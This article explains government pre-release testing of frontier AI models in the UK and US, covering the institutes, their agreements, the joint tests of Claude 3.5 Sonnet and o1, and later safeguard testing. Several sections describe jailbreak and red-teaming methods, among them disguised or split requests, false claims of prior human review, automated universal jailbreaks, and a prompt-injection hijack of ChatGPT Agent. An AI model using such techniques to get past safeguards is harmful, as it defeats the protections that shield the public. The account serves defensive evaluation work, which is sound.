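# Government review of frontier AI models before release in the United States and the United Kingdom

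## What a government review before release is, and who carries it out

In a government review before release, a government body tests an AI model before the developer offers it to the public. Official documents usually call this a "pre-deployment evaluation". The United Kingdom and the United States both set up institutes for this work following policy decisions in late 2023. Both rely mostly on voluntary agreements, under which developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI provide their models for testing.

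The reviews concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British body was then called, lacked the capacity to test every released model, so it chose models by estimated risk, using rough proxies such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be.

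### From training to the public

A developer trains a model by running it over huge amounts of text and other data, which sets its weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour. Further training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some of them. The company's staff may then use it internally, for programming or research. The company often releases it next to selected customers or partners, and then to the public, either as an online service or as a download of the weights. These stages overlap, and the testers may receive an intermediate version. In November 2025, for example, the AI Security Institute (the British body's present name) published results from a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

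The phrase "before release" therefore leaves the timing fairly open. A developer could use a model internally for months before any government tester saw it, and the test would still count as pre-release. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for government access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, although S&P Global (2026) and others have described them as days before public release. A developer can also ask the government about a model still under development, but the order sets no date for doing so and does not mention internal use. A test just before release comes too late if the danger lies inside the company, for example if someone steals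 the weights or the model misbehaves on the developer's own systems.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, proposes testing at intervals throughout a model's life. The institute would test a model when it overtook the best existing ones, even during training, and again after release if the developer added tools such as web search or if outsiders found new ways around its safeguards.

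### Why governments want access early

One reason to review models before release is to gain warning time. The UK government founded its institute with the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. In computer security, even a few weeks of warning are useful. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but it can equally help the people who maintain the software, who need time to write and distribute repairs. Under Trump's order, the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get a model early, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

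The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists several weak points in the plan: a major developer might decline to take part, the government might define the covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Early access also creates a security risk, because it gathers sensitive details about models in federal systems that hostile actors may try to break into.

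Governments also know things that developers do not. Judging whether a model would help a hostile hacking group or a weapons programme requires knowing what such people can already do and where they get stuck, and much of that is secret. The AI Security Institute made this point about risk modelling, which traces how a skill seen in a test could lead to actual harm. Its staff have access to such knowledge through experts from the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies, who work closely with them, according to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

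Outside testers are also more independent than a developer testing its own model, because they don't stand to earn money if the result permits a release. The AI Security Institute argued that this independence matters even in choosing which risks to test for. But it is only partial, because testers who can see models only with the developer's consent have a reason to keep that consent.

### What the testers do

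A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as how well it can break into computer networks. Testers may test this skill with "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Each success can be scored automatically. The AI Security Institute used such challenges to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It found continued improvement on these challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

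If the invented model scores high, the developer will want strong *safeguards*, the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The developer can train the model to refuse to attack a stranger's network, add a classifier (a separate program that reads the traffic and blocks what looks dangerous), and monitor accounts for suspicious use. A user might still get the model to write the attack by posing as a security auditor. This is a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past the safeguards. Testers call a jailbreak "narrow" if it unlocks only a few kinds of harmful request and "universal" if it works across a wide range of them.

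*Red-teaming* is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the developer learns of the auditor trick before a criminal does. Company staff, hired experts and government testers do it. Before the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, the British AI Safety Institute and the company Faculty AI tried to get past the safeguards of language models. The institute reported that basic prompting worked immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. At the end of the process, the developer writes a *system card* reporting its tests and its reasons for releasing the model. In the invented case, the card would give the scores on network attacks, describe the auditor jailbreak and the repair, and explain why the developer thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

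Capabilities and safeguards are harder to separate in practice than in these definitions. A model that refuses to attack a network will fail the challenge however skilled it is, so evaluators may have to break the safeguards before they can measure the skill. Even then, they mostly get a lower bound on what the model can do, because a determined user may get more out of it by writing better prompts, connecting it to other software or training it further. In 2024 the AI Security Institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated actor could achieve.

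Reviewers also have little time. In 2024 the institute planned to begin with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If the results were worrying, it would do more manual work for another one to two weeks. Only a large jump in capability or further bad signs would lead to full red-teaming by experts, which can take several weeks and sometimes includes experiments on how much the model helps human volunteers. If a developer gave the American government its 30 days, that would be barely enough for the whole sequence.

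### Measurement, advice and permission

The word "review" can mean a measurement, advice or permission, and much of the argument about government testing comes from confusing the three. A measurement is a finding about the model, such as how many challenges it solved or how many hours a tester took to break its safeguards. Advice is a recommendation to the developer, such as closing a particular jailbreak before launch. Permission is a legal decision that the developer must obtain before releasing the model.

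The Associated Press compared government review of AI models to car safety testing in a story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. Its measurements lead to rules that manufacturers must follow, whereas frontier models have no comparable federal standard to meet.

The British institute says it only measures and advises. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that "AISI is not a regulator", that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", that it did not guarantee its feedback was accurate, and that it was not responsible for developers' decisions to release. Later that year it added that the field was too young for a test to serve as a certificate. By December 2025 the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was saying that its findings helped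 companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which gives testers a closer connection to those decisions but still leaves them to the companies.

American official texts make similarly modest claims. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST's announcement of the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, describes the institute's plan to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". Trump's 2026 order goes further, providing in section 3(c) that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under another clause, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer gains no legal protection from the order by submitting a model.

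Some observers dispute this description. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system whose terms the administration had still not published in October. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau in the Commerce Department, gave this view some support in July 2026, when he told a House committee that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". According to S&P Global, he said that companies now knew this and that the tools were for those that did not follow the order's pathway. A test under those conditions is still not a licence, because the order does not make release depend on it, but a developer that skips it takes a risk that the word "voluntary" does not convey.

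### The bodies and their powers

The powers of the main bodies, in outline:

| Body | Tests models? | Advises developers? | Can forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | Yes | Yes | No |
| CAISI, since autumn 2026 CAISSI, US Commerce Department | Yes, in unclassified tests | Yes | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA), US | Yes, under the 2026 order: classified tests of cyber capability | It may share its assessments | The order gives it no such power |
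| Office of the National Cyber Director, White House | The order gives it no tests to run | Mainly advises other agencies | The order gives it no such power |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), US Commerce Department | It relies on CAISI, according to its head | Not its task | Yes, for exports and foreign nationals |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff.

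The American centre has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. Its duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The duties include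 voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's, according to ABC News.

Other agencies handle the classified work. The NSA, the US agency for signals intelligence, shares responsibility with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Its director decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models", the category subject to the order's early access, but must first consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The cyber director's office may also be gaining influence over CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would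 answer to the cyber director and the president's science adviser. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the newest body, the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

BIS is the body in the table with a power to forbid, which comes from export law. It can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Just Security noted that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Export law also covers some transfers inside the United States, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as an export to that person's country. It is doubtful that this rule covers a foreigner who only types questions into a model.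 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that such a user never sees the weights or the code, so the developer has probably not "released" any technology.

Formally, BIS can block foreigners' access to a model but cannot ban it domestically. This distinction matters less when a developer cannot tell which of its users are foreign. In June 2026, a Commerce letter imposing such a restriction led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from everyone. When members of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot forbid anything itself, but BIS can use its measurements when deciding whether to restrict foreign access.

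## 2023 and 2024: the first agreements and the first published joint tests

The first promises of early access were vague. In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had explained what the companies would share. British officials had negotiated the wording with the companies, but according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the agreement meant.

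In July 2023 seven American developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, but they did not promise to give the government their models. NIST later said the US institute's evaluations would build on these commitments and on Biden's 2023 executive order.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 produced a statement on testing that was weaker than Sunak's description of it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to "work together on testing the safety of new AI models" before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They "recognised the importance"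 of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. Developers acknowledged a responsibility to test their own models, and governments acknowledged an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test them too, before and after release. The statement does not commit companies to hand over models or to wait for test results before release.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which deal more with disclosure than with access to models. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), Google and the other signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. A company could keep the second promise by disclosing that no government had tested its model. In August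 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information.

### What developers delivered

By February 2024, UK AISI had begun testing models before release, according to a progress report it listed. That spring, Politico reported that most of the big developers were not taking part. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised the story in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before deployment and that only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had by then released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model available to the public.

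The AI Security Institute's own account, in May 2024, was more positive in tone but hardly contradicts this. The institute wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" and reported having tested one frontier model before its release. It didn't name the model, which came from Google DeepMind if the newsletter was right.

It is hard to tell whether the other companies broke a promise. Going by Sunak's speech alone, they seem to have done so, but a company could cite the chair's statement to argue that it had promised nothing so specific.

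Access improved that summer. Anthropic's model card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, reported that the British institute had tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American one. The two institutes had signed an agreement in April to test models jointly. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the release, quoted the model card and suggested that the access had been shallow, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. Later in 2024, *Jade Leung*, Perrigo's TIME profile of the British institute's chief technology officer, reported that the institute had completed two pre-release tests.

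### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the institute's parent agency, called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry. Each sets up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after their public release. The agreements also cover joint research on measuring capabilities and risks and reducing the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on its feedback to the companies.

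NIST announced the agreements but did not publish the memoranda. The announcement does not define a "major new model" or specify how long before release the institute will receive one, which version it will receive, or whether testers may switch off the safeguards. It also does not mention any requirement that the company wait for the tests to finish, fix the problems they uncover, or explain a decision to release the model anyway. The unpublished memoranda may settle some of these points.

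### How the joint tests worked

The two safety institutes, US AISI and UK AISI, published their first joint results twelve weeks later. Their report of 19 November 2024 covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). A second report, on 18 December, covered OpenAI's o1, which had come out 13 days earlier (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both developers saw the findings before releasing their models.

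In the table, the figure in brackets is the score of the best comparison model in the same test.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
| Version tested | A pre-release version | An early version with faults in its use of tools and without all its safeguards |
| Length of access | A "limited period" | A "limited period" |
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | The same three and the upgraded Sonnet |
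| US: 40 hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving machine learning programs | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |
| Safeguards | Tested by both institutes | Not tested |

These scores are now out of date, though the test methods have held up better. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page in a database that ranks models by capability, lists o1 as first of 86 models at its release and 124th of 248 since then.

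Most of the tests ran the model as an agent, able to take actions on a computer and see the results. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software ran the command inside an isolated virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent everything back to the model. This repeated until the model solved the task or reached its limit, which was 100 messages in the American hacking tests.

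The testers gave the models ten attempts at each hacking challenge. Their main measure, "Pass@10", is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. This measure is lenient, but it fits the threat because an attacker can tell when an attempt has worked and loses only time on the failures. The testers also calculated "Pass@1", the average success rate of a single attempt.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

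The American testers took their 40 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public collection of "capture the flag" tasks from four professional-level competitions. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge, from two minutes to about 25 hours. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40. Neither Sonnet nor any comparison model solved a challenge that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

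The British testers chose 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that they or outside experts had written privately. Using private challenges reduces the risk that a model was trained on the challenges and their solutions. Experts rated each challenge by the skill needed to solve it, from none to that of a well-resourced nation state. Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 challenges rated for a technically minded person without security training, and 36% of the 14 rated for an "apprentice" with one to three years in the profession. No model solved any of the three challenges rated above apprentice level. The set could therefore be used to distinguish beginner from apprentice skill, but it had too few hard challenges to measure skill much above that.

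Only the American institute published biology results, which covered both models. It used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory research tasks that includes human experts' scores for comparison. Sonnet did worse than the experts on cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. The testers measured general laboratory skill with questions that did not directly concern weapons, and they left how that skill relates to weapons for further study.

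The software tests checked whether a model could speed up AI development. The US testers gave Sonnet nine tasks, such as improving a program that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. On a scale where the unimproved program scored 0% and the best human result scored 100%, Sonnet averaged 57%. The UK testers ran their own set of office-like and engineering tasks, about half of them adapted from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

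Both institutes also attacked Sonnet's safeguards, which performed poorly. The British team tried a jailbreak it had written for the earlier Sonnet, based on a publicly known technique, on the new model without changing it. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, the new Sonnet complied 78% of the time on a single attempt, and with 98% of the requests at least once in five attempts. The jailbreak barely affected accuracy on hard science questions, so an attacker would have lost little of the model's capability by using it. When Sonnet was acting as an agent, a simple template attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

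US AISI tried four jailbreaks and graded the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1, but at least half scored 4 or 5 with any of the four. US AISI and UK AISI noted that the weakness was consistent with earlier research on other public systems. Their summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, adds that developers have other ways of preventing misuse, which the institutes had not tested.

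Anthropic received the initial findings before the launch and released the model. The institutes did not publicly ask it to do otherwise. Their report opens with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release", and they described their work as a "partial assessment" with "preliminary" findings. Because of the disclaimer, the report cannot be read as approving the release or as finding the model too dangerous to sell.

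### o1

The December tests repeated the November ones with some changes. The institutes dropped the safeguards part without giving a reason, but the version they received lacked some of the protections planned for the public model, so testing its safeguards would have shown little about the public one. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking attempts, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

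NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reported that o1 performed largely on par with the comparison models, except in cryptography. It solved 18 of the 40 Cybench challenges, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three cryptographic challenges that none of them had. On the British challenges, o1 did no better than the upgraded Sonnet and possibly worse. The joint report gives o1's apprentice-level score on these challenges as 46% in one place and 36% in another, and the summary uses 36%.

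OpenAI mentioned the two institutes' tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results, which the institutes later published in their own report.

### What a pass rate on 40 tasks can show

The most striking result in the two reports is o1's score of 45%, against 35% for the best comparison models, one of which was o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier version. This gap does not clearly show an advance, because the 40 challenges are a small sample of those the testers could have chosen, and another 40 would have given different scores. The *standard error* estimates how much a score typically varies between samples of this size.

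Each challenge counts as 1 if the model solved it and 0 if it didn't. For a pass rate p, the standard deviation of these ones and zeros is √(p(1 − p)), which for 45% is about 0.50. US AISI and UK AISI divided this by the square root of one less than the number of tasks:

√(0.45 × 0.55) / √39 ≈ 0.080

The standard error is therefore 8 percentage points. As a rule of thumb, o1's rate on a very large pool of similar challenges would be within two standard errors of the measured rate, or between about 29% and 61%.

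For o1-preview, which scored 35%, the same formula gives a standard error of 7.6 points. If the two models had faced separate sets of challenges, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points, so a 10-point gap would be unsurprising even between equally capable models.

Both models faced the same 40 challenges, so much of the luck cancels out when their scores are compared. o1 solved all 14 that o1-preview had solved and four more. Calculated from these task-by-task differences, the standard error of the 10-point gap is about 5 points, smaller than if the two sets of results were treated as independent. The gap still rests on only four challenges that one model solved and the other did not. If the models were equally good, each of those four would be equally likely to go to either model, and all four would go to o1 one time in 16. So o1 was probably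 better at this kind of task, but the results are weak evidence of how much better.

The results of individual attempts help a little in interpreting the scores. o1 solved one of the new cryptographic challenges in all ten attempts, which is unlikely to be luck, and another in only one of ten. Of the 40 challenges, all five models solved the same 11 and none solved another 22, so only the remaining seven separated the models.

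The British apprentice-level scores are even weaker evidence. Sonnet solved five of the 14 challenges (36%), only one more than its predecessor (29%).

Adding tasks would reduce the error only slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. To get the standard error of a 45% score down to 2 points, the testers would need about 620 challenges. More tasks would also not remove errors caused by the test set-up. In December the institutes retested the upgraded Sonnet, which had been public since October, as a comparison model. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, while its score for improving machine learning programs fell from 57% to 49%. The testers had changed the number of attempts and the time limits in the machine learning test, and their December results cover eight tasks instead of nine. Comparing o1's 48% from December with Sonnet's 57% from November would suggest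 a large gap, but the two models nearly tied when tested under the same conditions.

### Elicitation

When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked badly. *Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. It matters most for dangerous skills, because criminals have months to find the right approach, while testers have perhaps weeks.

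Better prompts, further training and jailbreaks serve this purpose. The AI Security Institute also adjusts settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, and builds "scaffolding", software around the model that gives it tools and lets it recover from errors.

In the joint tests, staff first ran the model on a set of practice tasks and read the transcripts to find avoidable errors that would lead them to underestimate it. They corrected the prompts and tools, then ran the real test. Keeping the practice tasks separate matters because testers who tune their set-up on the test tasks will overestimate the model.

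The biology tests show most clearly how much this work can change a result. With a programming tool and standard biology software, Sonnet went from well below the human experts to slightly above them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The same tools made no clear difference to its answers about cloning. o1 also scored below the experts on cloning, but it matched them when the testers asked each question 20 times and took the most frequent answer. A report based only on single answers would have missed this ability, which any user willing to repeat the questions could draw out.

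The British team testing hacking skills had an expert give Sonnet hints or correct its steps on challenges it had failed alone. In one challenge, Sonnet reliably found two of three weaknesses but could not exploit the third, which was cryptographic, however many hints it got. In another, it failed even when the expert supplied the strategy and part of the code. These failures are better evidence of a real limit than a score of zero in an automated test, though they cover only a few tasks and one expert's ideas of how to help.

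The version of OpenAI's o1 that the testers received often called tools incorrectly or formatted its output in ways their software could not read. The testers added simple ways for the model to recover and ran everything again, but they warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. In a British exercise that required working with unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 73% for its predecessor, o1-preview. The newer model is unlikely to have been that much less capable, so the faults may well have lowered its score.

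A fixed budget can also understate ability, more for some models than for others. Sonnet's success rate on Cybench fell by less than one point when the American testers counted only solutions reached within 50 messages instead of 100, which suggests that a larger budget would not have helped it much. But o1 kept solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so its 45% success rate may partly reflect the message limit. The AI Security Institute was still working on this problem in 2026, when it argued that tests of agents need to account for the computing power a model uses during the test.

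Some flaws in a test make a model look stronger than it is. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model eliminate wrong answers without knowing the right one. When the US testers made 200 of the sequence questions open-ended, o1 and most of the comparison models did worse. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 for a length of 379.

### Time and access

Two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, the AI Security Institute published its *Early lessons*, which set out what testers need from developers. The first item is a "helpful only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. This version lets testers measure a skill directly instead of spending their limited time on jailbreaks. The institute also wanted to switch other safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the company's evaluation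 staff and see their results. Finally, it wanted guarantees that the company would not record the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can prepare its next model for them.

The US institute had some of this access by then. It used a helpful-only version of the upgraded Sonnet to grade the answers obtained by jailbreaks, since the ordinary model might have refused to read them. The joint report does not mention using that version to measure Sonnet's hacking or biology skills, the purpose the British institute had in mind.

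Time was scarcer, so the British institute designed its experiments and drafted its reports before a model arrived, which let staff start testing at once. The published tests still show signs of haste. In the Sonnet exercise, the British team ran some software tasks fewer times than planned and may have counted some technical breakdowns as failures by the model. In the o1 report, it said that time constraints kept it from assessing the upper limit of the model's hacking abilities.

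The institute considered doing most of the work earlier, on a "proxy" model similar to the one the developer would release. Nobody had yet defined how similar it would have to be. The o1 test shows why the similarity matters. The institutes tested an early version with faulty tool use and incomplete safeguards, and they made "no claims about the performance of other versions of o1", including the one that OpenAI released.

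## 2025 to mid-2026: testing safeguards, and models that notice the test

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, and their priorities changed too. After the British renaming in February, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, told Fortune (2025) that the government no longer seemed to treat bias and discrimination as a priority, although it had earlier promised to address such harms through the institute. He saw no clear plan for anyone else to address them. Crime got more attention. In 2025 AISI described how it tracks criminal uses of AI, and it later built tests of how much models help with fraud and cybercrime. Despite its new name, it also continued some of its earlier work, including research on loss of control and on how chatbots persuade people.

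The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. Its new mission put more weight on American leadership in standards, national security and innovation, according to BABL AI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Partners with Anthropic and OpenAI*, but the centre kept its agreements with the two companies. In his AI Action Plan, Trump then directed CAISI to work with American developers to protect private companies from AI security risks, including hackers, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025).

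AISI's posts for 2025 include no third joint report like those on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The joint work that became public that year was mostly about safeguards. The institutes were now helping the companies repair weak safeguards as well as measuring how weak they were.

### How a safeguard test runs

A safeguard test measures how hard it is to make a model do what its developer wants it to refuse. The developer usually layers trained refusals, classifiers and account bans, and an outsider who gets a refusal often can't tell which layer caused it. Testers work much faster if they can test each layer separately.

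Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the institutes a range of model versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers start with the "helpful-only" version so that they can score later answers against its full ones. They need this comparison because a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model agrees to help but gives useless answers. The testers then develop an attack on a weakly protected version and refine it as they add back the other layers of protection.

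They also get information that ordinary users don't. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, and its detailed content rules. It also showed testers the scores that its classifiers gave to each message. Ordinary users learn only whether a message got through. With the scores, testers can also tell whether a change of wording brought a message closer to getting through, and can keep revising in that direction.

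OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes similar access for UK AISI, which could read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for biological misuse. OpenAI also switched off account bans for the testers so that they wouldn't lose their accounts in the middle of an attack.

With this much access, testers can find holes that a criminal would probably miss, and OpenAI said that AISI found some of this kind. The access makes up for real attackers having more time and people, and it means the results do not depend on the design staying secret. But a successful attack by government testers does not by itself show that the public product was easy to break, so a useful account of a test has to include the access the testers had.

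When testers find a weakness, they report it, the developer fixes it, and the testers attack again. They repeat the attack because a developer can easily block one prompt while similar prompts still work. AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May 2025 through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting about once a week.

### The accounts of September 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI published their accounts on 12 September 2025. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* followed a day later, and NIST's notice on 25 September. The two government publications were short and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Most of what the public knows about the government testers' findings therefore comes from the companies being tested, which had no obligation to mention weaknesses they hadn't fixed.

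The fastest fix was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI's staff understand how the system was built, and when they attacked it after release, they found two new security flaws. OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make the flaws impossible to exploit, but the team got past them by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

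This case is a good argument for continuing to test after release. CAISI had seen the product early but found the attack on the released version. The testers' first conclusion was also wrong, and they corrected it only because they kept working on the problem.

AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on vulnerabilities in its safeguards against biological misuse. They included universal jailbreaks against the monitoring system and faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content through without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product, fixed how it enforced its rules, and trained some classifiers further. OpenAI says AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before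 finishing. That depends on how well bans work against someone who keeps opening new accounts, which the test could not measure because bans were switched off.

The institutes also tested several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", its system for spotting jailbreaks, before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Some attacks falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the material. Others disguised harmful requests or split them into innocent-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the weakness that let false review claims work, but after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness. It did not say how long these repairs took. The testers had also built a program that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences in September.

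A one-day repair of a conventional software flaw is a poor guide to how quickly a developer can fix a classifier. A software flaw is usually in a specific piece of code that an engineer can correct, whereas a classifier has to judge an almost unlimited range of wordings, and making it stricter will also block more legitimate users.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

By December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

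AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique. On the later one, the work took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The figure comes from one pair of systems, which AISI did not name, so readers can't tell whether the same developer made both. Because the first attack used a known technique, the developer could have achieved much of the improvement just by blocking publicly known attacks. The comparison also covers biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend best.

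The same document shows that progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some very recent releases, while others took specialists many hours to break. AISI attributed the difference mostly to how much effort each company had put into safeguards and which systems it had chosen to protect with its best ones. It did not name the companies that were doing badly because it did not intend to compare developers. This probably makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but customers cannot use the report to avoid poorly protected products.

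A model's safeguards could also be strong in one area and weak in another. AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily outside biology, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Models with downloadable weights were especially hard to safeguard, because a user can cheaply train away the refusals and run the model without monitoring. The developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

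More capable models were not clearly better at resisting attacks. AISI compared models' scores on hard science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

The government promised to publish the report regularly, but AISI had listed no second edition by late November 2026. The most relevant newer result is from February 2026, when the institute introduced "boundary point jailbreaking", an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes the seven-hour figure harder to interpret, because once someone has written the program, the next attack may take very little expert time. The number of attempts and moderation flags may then be a better measure of difficulty.

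### What "no universal jailbreak found" supports

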